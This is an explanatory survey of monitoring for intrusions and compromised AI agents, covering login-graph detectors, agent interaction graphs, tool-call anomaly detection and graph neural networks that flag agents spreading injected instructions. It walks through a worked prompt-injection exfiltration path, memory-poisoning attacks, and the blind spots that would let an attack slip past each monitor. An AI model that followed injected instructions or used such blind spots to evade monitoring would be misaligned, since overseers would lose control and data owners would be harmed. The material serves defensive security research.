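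Hopper scores unclear paths using three counts from the past 30 days: the number of days on which the rarest login before the switch occurred, the same count for the rarest login from the switch onwards, and the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last. For each count, Hopper finds the share of past paths that were more common, and it multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three counts would score 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.92. Hopper raises an alert if the score is at least as high as the lowest score on its list of the month's most suspicious paths. The security team sets the length of that list through a daily budget of alerts.

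An alert requires both a switch of credentials and a new machine. Most of the 24,000 rare logins at Dropbox therefore raise no alert, because employees on call use their own accounts.

### Hopper's results at Dropbox

The Dropbox data contain 784,459,506 successful logins over 15 months, from January 2019 to April 2020, by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. Ho and colleagues removed more than 99% of these logins before the analysis, leaving about 3.5 million. Most of those removed were by-products of Windows, such as print jobs, that don't give anyone access to a machine.

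Dropbox had found no real lateral movement in its network, so the researchers tested on simulated attacks. The company's red team, an in-house group that simulates attacks, carried out one. A program generated another 326 by inserting false logins into the records. These attacks started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees and varied in the attacker's goal and stealth. Some simulated attackers used only connections that legitimate users had made before, and some used a credential only while its owner was logged in.

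Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, including the red team's. It raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, just under nine a day. The best earlier detector the researchers tested would have raised 27,927 false alarms to detect as many attacks. Nine of the 18 missed attacks involved errors in the company's records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner. The other nine followed well-used connections, and Hopper would have caught them with a budget of 11 alerts a day for unclear paths instead of five.

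Hopper counted as successful if it flagged any login in an attack, which is a fair standard because an analyst who confirms one can trace the rest. The simulated attacks are weaker evidence because the program that generated them often built in the behaviour that Hopper tests for. One type of attack, for example, ended when the intruder reached a machine that the first victim could not access. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that Hopper could miss an intruder whose first victim already has broad access, since that intruder needs no new credentials. An intruder could also leave a program on a shared server, wait more than 24 hours, and act just after an administrator logs in. Hopper would then attribute the malicious login to the administrator.

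The only attack in those 396 days was the red team's exercise, so Dropbox's analysts would have reviewed 3,560 false alarms to find it. That precision is very poor, but the workload is manageable because a small team can read nine alarms a day.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Hopper's records belong to Dropbox, so other researchers cannot test their detectors on them. Most use two public data sets. Los Alamos National Laboratory published the LANL data in 2015. The data cover 58 days of logins on the laboratory's real network of about 16,000 machines, including a red team exercise. DARPA, the US defence research agency, published OpTC in 2020. It covers nine days on a simulated network of 1,000 workstations, with attacks during the last three days.

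In July 2026, Larroche, of the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, retested Pikachu, Euler and Argus on both datasets. He kept nearly all the harmless events that the original tests had left out. His LANL data contain 369,569,626 events, of which 702 are malicious. The results below are percentages, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

| Detector, on LANL | AUC as first reported | AUC in 2026 | Average precision as first reported | Average precision in 2026 |
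|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 94 | 78.28 | none given | 0.00 |
| Euler | 99.12 | 97.97 | 5.23 | 0.02 |
| Argus | 99.83 | 98.44 | 32.27 | 0.09 |

Argus's AUC fell by little more than one point, but its average precision fell from 32.27% to 0.09%. An AUC of 98.44% means that, on average, 1.56% of the harmless logins, or about 5.8 million, ranked above a malicious one. Argus's average precision was still several hundred times that of a random ranking, which would be about 0.0002%.

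Several choices in the original tests had made the task easier:

- **Login protocol.** Euler and Argus used only logins made with NTLM, an older Windows protocol. The LANL red team happened to use NTLM, so this removed many harmless logins and none of the labelled attacks. Real intruders can also use other protocols.
- **Accounts.** Pikachu's test left out a random selection of users whom the red team had not compromised. A defender cannot do this without already knowing who is compromised.
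- **Merging.** Euler and Argus treated all logins between the same two machines in one window as a single item. The length of the window then changed the number of harmless and malicious items, and with it the score, even if the detector was no more accurate.
- **Period.** The Argus test stopped after day 14. The exercise ended on day 30, and the quiet weeks that followed give a better estimate of how many false alarms a detector raises.

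Larroche changed these choices together, so his results do not show how much of the drop each one caused.

DARPA described the attacks in OpTC but did not label individual events, so researchers had to decide which ones were malicious. The Pikachu and Euler teams labelled every connection from a compromised machine, which gives about 25,000 malicious events. This includes the machine's ordinary traffic, so a detector is credited for flagging harmless connections. An alternative method labels only connections made by known malicious programs and any processes they started. It finds 563 events but misses attacks that work through a standard Windows service. Larroche combined this method with the red team's report and a manual search of the logs. After removing duplicates, he had 1,354 malicious events, of which only 244 were lateral movement. The rest included noisier activity such as network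 scanning.

| Detector, on OpTC | AUC as first reported | AUC in 2026, all malicious events | AUC in 2026, lateral movement only | Average precision as first reported | Average precision in 2026, all malicious events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 99 | 86.02 | 50.74 | none given | 0.52 |
| Euler | 88.8 | 84.31 | 52.90 | 8.8 | 0.51 |
| Argus | 99.7 | 79.75 | 43.23 | 80.74 | 3.36 |

On lateral movement alone, Pikachu and Euler did about as well as guessing, Argus did worse, and no detector's average precision exceeded 0.01%. Much of their apparent performance on OpTC came from detecting other things. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of detectors that use records of programs and files. It argues that counting large numbers of port scans as attacks inflates the results and hides how poorly the detectors find the steps that matter.

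The re-evaluation may somewhat understate the three detectors' performance. Larroche used the settings that had worked best in the original papers, and other settings might suit the fuller data better. He also tested the basic version of Euler, without an additional alerting stage that processes its output. King and Huang report that this stage raised precision from 24.3% to 98.6% on real network traffic, but Larroche's results don't show whether that gain would hold on his version of the data.

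### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

Even a detector with a very low false positive rate has poor precision on data like these. If M events are malicious and B are harmless, a detector with recall R and false positive rate F has

precision = R·M / (R·M + F·B).

At a false positive rate of 0.1% on the LANL data, a detector would flag about 370,000 of the 369.6 million harmless logins, or roughly 6,500 a day. If it also caught all 702 malicious logins, its precision would be 702 / 370,271, or about 0.2%, the highest possible at that false positive rate. For half of its alerts to be real, a detector that caught all the malicious logins could flag only one harmless login in about 526,000.

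Testing on a smaller sample with a higher proportion of malicious events hides the problem. Zhou and colleagues report recall, F1 and AUC of about 99% on LANL for their detector, LMDetect. They used 17,000 harmless events and 400 malicious ones, with 60% of them for training. In those proportions, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 17 false alarms, and precision can reach 96%. On the full data, the same false positive rate gives the 0.2% precision above. Larroche also objects to training on LANL's labels because all the malicious events belong to one simulated intrusion, and a defender would not have labelled events from part of an intrusion to help detect the rest.

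*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 on LANL's red team events. On Larroche's version of the data, those figures would mean about 60 false alarms in 369.6 million logins, but the paper used a subset of 24 million logins. The researchers also tuned the rule that triggers an investigation, 25 logins from one machine in 10 seconds, to the red team's behaviour, so their results give little evidence of how well the system would detect an intruder who moves more slowly.

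Almost all of LANL's 702 malicious logins came from one computer, so an analyst who found a single one near the top of the list could uncover the others. Average precision is therefore arguably too strict a measure. But a detector that ranked just one malicious login first would have an average precision of at least 1/702, or 0.14%. Argus averaged 0.09% over ten runs, so it did not reliably rank even one first.

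A security team may learn more from the share of attacks that a detector finds within a fixed number of alerts. In a 2025 study, Larroche measured this on OpTC, using an earlier set of labels. If analysts had investigated the ten most suspicious connections in every six-minute window, his detector would have found 6.2% of the lateral movement and Argus 2.7%. He argues that finding 5% of several hundred malicious connections is enough to expose an attack. But the analysts would have had to investigate 2,400 connections a day, compared with nine a day for Hopper.

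### Applying these methods to agents

Hopper's advantage comes from assuming that a person has one account, seldom needs another, and uses a small set of machines. Ho and colleagues designed it to detect intruders who move by hand, and excluded malicious software that spreads by itself. They also removed much of the automated activity from the data, including about 30 edges between machines that accounted for more than 16 million of the 19.5 million logins left after the first round of cleaning.

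An edge was a candidate for removal if it occurred about as often as an hourly job, appeared on at least half of the days, and used an account that did not belong to an employee. Deploy's hourly login to the file server meets these criteria. Dropbox's security team reviewed each edge before removing it, and found that the accounts had low privileges and could run only a few commands. A careful reviewer would probably keep Deploy's edge because its account can change the firm's cloud settings. But filters of this kind remove the regular machine activity that agents produce.

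Ho and colleagues did not test Hopper on agents, so what follows is an inference from its rules. Suppose the office manager asks Planner for last month's customer figures, and Planner passes the request to Data, which logs in to the database with the service account. If the records connected these steps, the office manager would be the causal user. The path would switch from her credentials to the service account's and reach a database she has never opened. It would meet both of Hopper's tests, even though the firm set up the agents to work this way. The attack in the example takes the same route from Planner to Data, so an exception that suppressed this false alarm would also suppress the alarm for the attack.

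Hopper's false alarms at Dropbox give this inference some support. Of the 2,216 that came from clear switches, about half occurred when a legitimate user switched credentials through a script or a service account: 41.5% involved administrators' scripts for setting up laptops, and about 10% involved employees' laptops reaching a service through a special account. Hopper also ignored some 42,000 logins in which employees used approved service accounts, because these would have looked like clear switches. In a firm that relies on agents, such logins could make up most of the traffic.

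Shared agents would also make it harder to identify what caused a request. Hopper had few unclear paths partly because most Dropbox employees logged in directly to the server they needed, and most servers did not log in to others. If 200 employees send requests to one planning agent, each request it passes on has up to 200 possible causes from the previous 24 hours. A token that records the delegation chain, where one exists, could identify the actual cause.

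Hopper also fails at the shared folder. It joins two logins only if the first ends on the machine where the second begins. Data's and Deploy's logins both end at the file server and no login begins there, so Hopper finds no path from Data to Deploy.

Edge scoring does no better on this attack. If Data has written to the folder before, every internal login in the example is already in the graph of past logins and so scores 0.

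### Signals from machine accounts

Some signals concern a single account and can be detected without tracing a path through the access records. They may work better for agents than for employees, because a machine account often has a narrower purpose.

The first use of a permission has the clearest measurement of these signals. A similar rule produced 1,600 alerts a month at Dropbox, so the signal is of little use alone, but Hopper made it useful by combining it with a switch of credentials. The other half of Hopper's test is a mismatch between the user and the account. For agents, the equivalent is a request from a combination of agent, account and person that does not normally occur. Dropbox's figures do not show how well this would work, because Hopper excluded approved service accounts from the test.

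Two studies measure departures from a role, but for machines and programs rather than accounts. *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning* (Powell, 2021) groups machines by the network services they provide and flags a connection when a machine contacts a kind of machine that is new to it. One version of the method raised about 30 alerts a day on 125 important systems, and the number stabilised after about 15 days of history. Yan and colleagues compare the behaviour of each program, file and network connection with what its name, path or port would suggest, and report better detection than six earlier systems. An agent's role is harder to learn because its work varies.

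A login has a new source location when the account connects from a machine, network or region it has not used before. Ho and colleagues compared Hopper with a detector that used machine location as one of its inputs. With as many false alarms as Hopper, that detector found 47.7% of the attacks, but this result does not isolate the effect of location.

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Larroche tested the remaining two signals. One is activity from a dormant credential, such as the key of an agent that the firm stopped using months ago. The other is use of a decoy credential, a fake key that the firm leaves where an intruder might find it. Both should produce few false alarms, since nobody has a regular reason to use either key. Some would still occur, for example when a yearly job uses a dormant key or when an agent trying to finish its task tests a key it has found.

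The table applies the six signals to the example and to the alternative in which an attacker steals the key to the service account that Data and Deploy share.

| Signal | Hidden instruction in an email | Stolen service account key |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a permission | No | No, the account already uses the database and the cloud account |
| New source location | No | Yes, unless the attacker works from inside one of the containers |
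| Dormant credential in use | No | No, the account is in use every hour |
| Mismatch of user and agent | No | Yes, if the log identifies the container |
| Departure from the account's role | No | Only if the attacker does something that neither agent does |
| Use of a decoy credential | No | Only if the attacker also tries a decoy |

Separate accounts for Data and Deploy would improve the second column but not change the first. A thief with Data's key could no longer change the cloud account, and the attempt would show up as a first use of a permission. But a detector that follows Larroche's recommendations for OpTC would miss Deploy's transfer to the outside address entirely, since he advises dropping all traffic to external machines.

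## Recording what agents do as an interaction graph

Login records can show that Data's account opened the customer database, but not that a stranger's email led to it. To connect the two, a monitor needs a record of what each agent read, asked for and did. An interaction graph arranges that record so an investigator can follow a request from one agent to the next. Its nodes are agents, tools and resources, and its edges are the messages, tool calls and data transfers that took place.

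### What a trace contains

A full record of an agent's run includes the prompts sent to the model and its responses, messages to and from other agents, tool calls with their inputs and results, and reads and writes of memory. Memory here means notes or documents the agent keeps from one task to the next.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity, organises such events into traces. A trace is a tree of spans. Each span describes one operation and contains its start and end times, the span's own identifier and the identifier of its parent span, which describes the operation that started it. If Inbox calls Planner and Planner calls Data, an investigator can follow the parent identifiers from Data's span back to Inbox's.

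OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for these operations, such as `invoke_agent` for calling an agent and `execute_tool` for using a tool. A span can also record the agent's name and identifier, the conversation and the data source used. The conventions cover agents that run in the same process as well as remote ones, so Inbox's handover to Planner can appear in a trace even though it crosses no network.

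By default, software that follows the conventions leaves the model's instructions and the chat history out of the trace unless the firm opts in. The firm in the example has a reason not to, because Inbox's chat history consists of other people's mail. Without opting in, its traces would show that Inbox called Planner, but not the content of the request.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions in each of five versions, including MCP operations in version 1.39 and a retrieval operation in 1.40. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" and the repository had no official release. OpenTelemetry tells developers of older reporting software to keep using the old names unless a user asks for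 the new ones. A team that combines traces from two agent frameworks may therefore find the same event under different names.

### Building the graph

Suppose the attack on the four-agent firm begins at 9.01, just after one of Deploy's hourly runs. With full recording, the monitor obtains the edges below. Each edge points in the direction the information travels, so a read is recorded as an edge from the resource to the reader.

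| Step | Time | Recorded event | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.01 | Inbox's mail tool returns an email | Outside sender → Inbox |
| 2 | 9.02 | Inbox gives Planner a task | Inbox → Planner |
| 3 | 9.03 | Planner asks Data for records, and Data queries the database | Planner → Data, database → Data |
| 4 | 9.04 | Data writes a file | Data → shared folder |
| 5 | 10.00 | Deploy reads the file and sends it out | Shared folder → Deploy, Deploy → outside address |

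The simplest graph has one node for each agent and resource, and it contains a route from the outside sender to the outside address. But it would contain the same route if Deploy had read the folder and sent a file at 9.00, a minute before the email arrived, and had done nothing since. The email could not have caused that transfer. This graph cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not record the order of events.

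One remedy is to give each agent a new node in every round. Write (a, t) for agent a in round t. The graph then has two kinds of edge:

- An edge through time, from (a, t) to (a, t+1), means that the agent carries something over from one round to the next.
- An edge between agents, from (a, t) to (b, t+1), means that b receives in round t+1 what a sent in round t.

Every edge leads forward in time, so a route can only connect an event to later ones. The attack becomes (Inbox, 1) → (Planner, 2) → (Data, 3) → (Deploy, 4). On the other morning, Deploy acts in round 1 and Inbox in round 2, so no route leads from the email to the transfer.

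The firm's agents do not take turns, so its monitor would create a new node each time an agent starts a run. Timestamps on the edges would also rule out impossible routes if the search followed edges in time order, but they work less well for a busy agent. If Planner handles 40 more tasks after the malicious one, a search by time alone connects the email to all 40. With a separate node for each run, the search connects the email to later tasks only if Planner keeps information between runs. If Planner starts each task with an empty context and no stored notes, the monitor can leave out the edges through time that link its runs.

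To decide this, the monitor needs records of memory operations. Before the June move, OpenTelemetry listed eight standard operations, including retrieval from a data store but none specifically for writing to memory. A framework can report a memory write as an ordinary tool call, but the team then has to recognise which tools write to memory.

### The missing edge from Data to Deploy

The attack passes from Data to Deploy through a file. Parent identifiers do not connect the two agents because Deploy's scheduled run starts a new trace with no parent in the old one. OpenTelemetry allows a span to link to a span in another trace, but Deploy would need the identifier of Data's write. An ordinary file does not contain that identifier, so the monitor has to infer the edge from the folder.

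| What the monitor records | What it can connect |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Outside sender's email to Data; Deploy does not appear |
| Also tool calls, without their inputs | Data wrote something and Deploy read something, with no proof that it was the same file |
| Also the names of the files | The whole route from the email to the outside address |

A fingerprint of the file's contents would make the last row more reliable by showing that Deploy read the version that Data wrote. The edge would still show only that Data's text reached Deploy, not that Deploy acted on it. For a widely shared drive, an interaction graph has fewer edges than a permission graph, because it connects two agents only when one read a file after the other wrote it.

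### Checking nodes, edges and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that builds such a graph while agents run and checks it at three levels. The monitor starts with a static graph of all the interactions the system's configuration allows, then adds the interactions that occur during a run, with their times and contents. In the example firm, a message from Planner to Deploy would stand out at once because the static graph has no such edge.

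The first test system was an email assistant with three agents. A Classifier sorts incoming mail, a Summarizer condenses important messages, and a Responder answers routine ones. The second was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft in which an orchestrator directs agents that read files, browse the web and run code.

A node check compares one agent or tool with its declared role. The Responder, for example, is allowed to check whether the user is free. In one staged attack, a stranger emails to ask what the user is doing, and the Responder requests the calendar details and sends them to the stranger. The request for details exceeds the Responder's role, so the monitor marks the node as abnormal.

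An edge check examines what passes between two nodes. Another email contains a link to a malicious website and a request that the assistant forward the email to a third person. The monitor looks for instructions hidden in the message and for unsafe tool inputs, such as a recipient the user did not authorise. The Responder's instructions allowed it to forward mail "if necessary", so a check for forbidden actions alone would have missed the forwarding.

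A path check looks for a sequence of steps that is risky as a whole. In one attack on Magentic-One, the user asks for help with a text file. The file contains a claim that its contents can only be seen by running it as a program. The orchestrator passes the script to the agent that runs code, and the script uploads a private settings file to an outside server. In the published trace, the file also includes what looks like an earlier conversation in which the code-running agent asks whether the script is safe and the user says yes. Reading files and running code are both normal in this system, but running text from a file as a program that connects to an outside server matches a known attack pattern.

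Language models made most of these judgements. The team used IBM's Granite Guardian to check nodes and LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source guardrails, to check edges. If a path looks suspicious but its nodes and edges do not, the monitor checks them again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person. Other detectors use a neural network trained on the graph to pick out infected agents.

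He and colleagues note that the two attacks on the email assistant followed routes that harmless mail also takes, so the monitor could not detect them from paths alone and had to rely on the contents. The same would be true at the example firm, where a pattern such as "outside mail, database query, outgoing file" fits both the attack and a customer's request for a copy of her own records.

The monitor detected the attacks in both case studies, which shows that its three checks can catch attacks of these kinds. He and colleagues call this strong empirical support, but they do not report a detection rate or a false positive rate, so a security team could not estimate how many alarms to expect each week. They also do not measure how much the monitor slows the agents down, though they acknowledge that maintaining the graph could add substantial overhead in large systems.

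### Learning the normal order of tool calls

SentinelAgent relies on models and security staff to describe suspicious behaviour in advance. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead learns normal behaviour from past runs. It uses only the tool calls recorded at a gateway, including their inputs, outputs and order, so it does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptoms (A1), looks up which departments suit the patient's symptoms (A2), and then gets a checklist from each of those departments, such as orthopaedics (B) and psychiatry (M). For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, both A1 → A2 → B → M and A1 → A2 → M → B are normal.

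TraceAegis learns from such runs in three steps:

1. It assigns each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool has appeared in any run, and lowers the level numbers until they are consistent across all runs. A1 gets level 1, A2 level 2, and B and M both get level 3, since they can occur in either order.
2. It splits each run into units that use one tool per level. Both runs above yield the same two units, A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M.
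3. A language model writes a rule for each unit by combining examples. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, the rule lists both as valid reasons for going there.

Splitting the sequences into units reduces what the detector has to learn. The agent can consult 18 departments, so a patient who needs three of them could produce 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 different sequences, all made up of the same 18 units.

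The detector splits a new run in the same way and first checks whether each unit appeared in earlier runs. A run that calls B before A1 fails this structural check. If the run passes, a language model checks whether the inputs satisfy the rules. A run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this semantic check.

The team tested the method on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences of calls, for example because a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. The others had familiar sequences but wrong contents, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. The team compared the method with five language models without the learned structure and rules, but not with another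 purpose-built detector. The table gives results for three of the models, in per cent.

| Model and agent | Precision, model alone | Recall, model alone | Precision with TraceAegis | Recall with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 94.0 | 77.7 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 95.0 | 75.7 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 97.5 | 77.7 | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 95.5 | 49.0 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
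| Gemma-3-27B, clinic | 59.2 | 76.0 | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, purchasing | 98.1 | 34.7 | 76.7 | 71.3 |

Recall rose for all five models on both agents, while precision fell in five of the ten comparisons. On the purchasing agent, the detector caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. Familiar sequences with wrong contents were harder to detect, and it caught 130 of 150 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with Gemma. Splitting runs into units contributed more than the rules did. DeepSeek-V3's F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the splitting, partly because the rules for different departments ran together, and to 0.908 without the rules.

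The precision figures depend on an unusually high share of abnormal runs. They are consistent with a test on 300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs. In that test, DeepSeek-V3 raised about 10 false alarms on the clinic agent, a false positive rate of 3.3%. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the same detector would raise about 33 false alarms for each abnormal run, and its precision would fall from 96.7% to about 3%.

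Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies its findings by running the code, and writes a report. An internal red team hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent either write the report before verifying its findings or run a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%). This is better evidence than the generated runs because it comes from a working product, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many ordinary runs TraceAegis flagged.

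In the example firm, the structural check would probably not flag Data, which queries the database and writes files as part of its job. It would flag Deploy if Deploy had never sent a file out before. But Liu and colleagues present their method as analysis of completed runs, so the records would already have left the firm by the time the check ran.

### Adding components and permissions

A trace can show that Deploy sent a file, but not whether anyone approved the tool it used or whether the file came from a trusted source. Agent-BOM, the two-layer graph from Li and colleagues, adds this information by labelling events for trust, integrity, authorisation and user confirmation. It also has edges for messages between agents and for the memory they share.

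An auditor can write the backward and forward searches into a rule, together with the conditions that make a path a violation. In the example, a rule could start from Deploy's outgoing transfer. The backward search goes through the folder, Data, Planner and Inbox to an email labelled untrusted. The forward search confirms that the file left the firm. The rule reports a violation if the source is untrusted, the data left the firm and no user confirmed the transfer. SentinelAgent could follow the same route, but Agent-BOM would also show in the same graph which tools, prompts and permissions made each step possible.

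Li and colleagues wrote ten rules of this kind, one for each entry in a list of risks to agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Their four staged attacks on OpenClaw together covered the list. In one, the attacker disguises a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the command and runs it. The audit starts from the deletion, finds the same command in memory and traces it to the attacker's message in the earlier session. In another attack, someone alters a message from a planning agent to one of two workers, and the altered task spreads to the second worker.

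The rules and the attacks came from the same list, and the team reports no error rates, so the evaluation reveals little about performance on unfamiliar attacks. Li and colleagues describe Agent-BOM as a basis for auditing and do not claim that it detects every attack or avoids false alarms.

### When normal behaviour varies

The main objection to these methods is that agents have good reasons to vary their behavior from day to day. An agent may try another tool after an error or find a shorter way to do a task. A detector that accepts only previously recorded behavior flags these harmless changes, but if the team widens the definition of normal until the alarms stop, the detector may miss attacks.

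He and colleagues considered treating every unpredicted path as a possible attack, but rejected the idea because it would cause many false positives. SentinelAgent instead infers harmful behaviour from each agent's abilities, tool permissions and known weaknesses, and security experts review the result. This approach tolerates new but harmless paths, but detection depends on how well the experts anticipate attacks.

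Liu and colleagues use levels and units, which allow tools to run in any order where past runs show that the order does not matter. New runs can add accepted relationships but never remove old ones. The model of normal behaviour can therefore expand as the agent behaves in new ways, but a malicious run that gets into the training data stays accepted.

Splitting also means that the structural check can miss a run that is odd only as a whole. A run that consults all 18 departments for one patient passes because it consists entirely of familiar units. The semantic check is also lenient. The model is instructed to accept two lists of conditions if at least one item in each has a similar meaning, and to ignore extra items that do not affect the main behaviour. An attacker might exploit this by adding a harmful request to an ordinary one.

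Agent-BOM's rules depend less on what behaviour is usual, because they look for an untrusted source together with a harmful effect. Some rules still require judging whether the agent's goal has drifted from the original request, which brings back part of the difficulty.

The evidence for the replies comes mostly from agents with little freedom. The clinic agent follows a fixed workflow, and the vulnerability agent follows a fixed sequence of stages with some choice within them. Learned order should work well for such agents, including Deploy, which does the same job every hour. Planner's tasks depend on what people ask for, however, and the TraceAegis results do not show that such an agent has a useful normal order.

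### What the trace leaves out

The graph is only as accurate as the reports it is built from, and most of those come from the agent framework. Li and colleagues assume that the collecting software reports faithfully, and He and colleagues assume that attackers have not compromised the monitor or the systems that run the agents. These assumptions are reasonable for many prompt injections, since the hidden text redirects the model while the framework continues to log its calls. They fail if the attacker can run code inside the agent's process, because that code could suppress or invent spans.

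Even a framework that reports accurately can leave gaps. If Data runs a script, the trace may contain only the tool call, not the files or connections the script opened. Adding operating system events to the graph can recover some of these. The gateway logs that TraceAegis uses are harder for an agent to falsify because a separate program writes them. However, they omit calls to tools that bypass the gateway, as well as the handover from Inbox to Planner, which happens inside the process they share. Li and colleagues warn that the graph will be incomplete if a framework does not report memory operations or messages between agents. In the example, one unreported read of the shared folder would remove the connection between the email and the transfer.

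## Detecting malicious instructions that spread between agents

Most of the monitors described so far compare an agent's behavior with its role or its past runs. Since early 2025, several research teams have built detectors that analyze the messages agents send one another and estimate which agents are serving an attacker. These detectors use graph neural networks, which classify each agent using its own text and the text of the agents that send it messages. Each also responds to a flagged agent by cutting it off, replacing it, or repairing what it wrote.

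### How an instruction spreads

A prompt injection can spread because the output of one redirected agent may enter another agent's input. The research covers three routes:

- Messages: an agent receives a request or an argument from another agent and passes on something based on it.
- Memory: an agent stores malicious text, or uses a database that contains it, and retrieves it in a later task.
- Tool output: a web page, file or search result brings the text in from outside.

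The wording of a malicious instruction can change each time one agent passes it to another. In the four-agent firm, Planner never reads the stranger's email, only the task that Inbox made from it. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases might catch the instruction in the email but miss it in the task.

In many of the published experiments, the agents spread a wrong answer. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight agents discuss a multiple-choice question about logical fallacies. Three are attackers who argue for option D. The five honest agents all start with the correct answer, A, but the group ends up agreeing on a wrong one.

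The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of agents whose output is malicious or incorrect after a given number of rounds. This includes agents that make ordinary mistakes, so the rate can fall even during an undefended attack. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case with school maths problems in which it fell from 14.16% before the discussion to 10.83% after three rounds, presumably because the agents corrected more errors than the attackers introduced.

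### From text to a score

A graph neural network starts from vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. A text encoder, which is a small language model, converts each agent's recent output into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The network then updates each agent's vector using those of its neighbours. Each update is called a layer, and after two layers an agent's vector contains information from agents two steps away. The network then converts each vector into a score between 0 and 1.

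A toy version for the example firm uses one number per agent, with higher numbers for stranger text. Inbox starts at 2 and the others at 0. In each layer, an agent's number is averaged with that of the agent that sends it messages. An agent that receives no messages keeps its number. The score is 1 / (1 + e^−(4x − 4)), where x is the agent's number after two layers.

| Agent | Receives messages from | Start | After one layer | After two layers | Score |
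|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | No agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Planner | Inbox | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Data | Planner | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Deploy | No agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Planner would score 0.02 based on its text alone, but the graph raises its score to 0.88 because Inbox sends it work. The higher score is useful if Inbox has redirected Planner, but Planner would get the same score if it had ignored the malicious task and written something harmless. Deploy's score stays low because the attack reaches it through a folder that this graph leaves out.

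A real network uses long vectors and learns how to combine them. Let h_i be the vector of agent i and e_ij a vector that summarises the messages between agents i and j. In Wang and colleagues' version, layer l computes

h_i(l) = COMB( h_i(l−1), AGGR{ ψ(h_j(l−1), e_ij) : j sends messages to i } )

The function ψ combines a neighbour's vector with the messages, AGGR merges the results for all the neighbours, and COMB merges that with the agent's own vector. Training adjusts these functions' parameters until compromised agents score close to 1 and the others close to 0.

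### G-Safeguard and edge pruning

G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2025, learns from labelled attacks. The team generated conversations between agents, made some of them attackers, and labelled the attackers in the data used to train the neural network. The attackers spread misinformation through prompts, followed malicious tool output, or had false information in their memories. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

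At the end of each round, the detector scores every agent and flags those that look compromised. G-Safeguard then removes their outgoing edges, so that they can no longer send anything to the others. If E(t+1) is the set of edges planned for the next round and F(t) the set of flagged agents, the pruning step is

E(t+1) ← E(t+1) \ { e_ij : i ∈ F(t), j any agent }

where the backslash means "without" and e_ij is the edge from i to j. A flagged agent still receives messages. Pruning also leaves alone anything the agent sent in earlier rounds.

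The team tested four arrangements of agents, or topologies. In a chain, each agent passes messages to the next; in a tree, the messages branch; in a star, they go through a central agent; and in a random topology, the connections between agents are random. On a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions from the CSQA test, the attack success rate after three rounds was 45.93% without a defence and 27.50% with G-Safeguard. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups without retraining. With 65 agents, the rate fell from 50.77% to 11.54%.

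When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools succeeded more often with the G-Safeguard defence than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, the attack success rate rose from 16.67% to 25.00%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. They present G-Safeguard as a way to limit further spread and leave prevention to future work.

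### Training without attack labels

A firm rarely has a collection of labelled attacks on its own agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations only. They made artificial attackers by picking agents at random and adding noise to their vectors:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖u

Here x is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length, u is a random direction and α sets the strength of the noise. Training pushes the vectors of normal agents together and those of altered agents away from them. BlindGuard builds each agent's vector from that agent's text, an average over its neighbours and an average over the whole group.

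At runtime, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents, including itself. Suppose there are five honest agents and three compromised ones, with a similarity of 1 within each set and 0 between them. The honest agents score −0.625 and the compromised ones −0.375, so the compromised agents rank as more anomalous. If two honest agents are then compromised, the scores reverse and the three remaining honest agents rank as more anomalous. Real vectors don't separate this cleanly, but a detector that compares each agent with the group needs to act while most of the agents are still honest.

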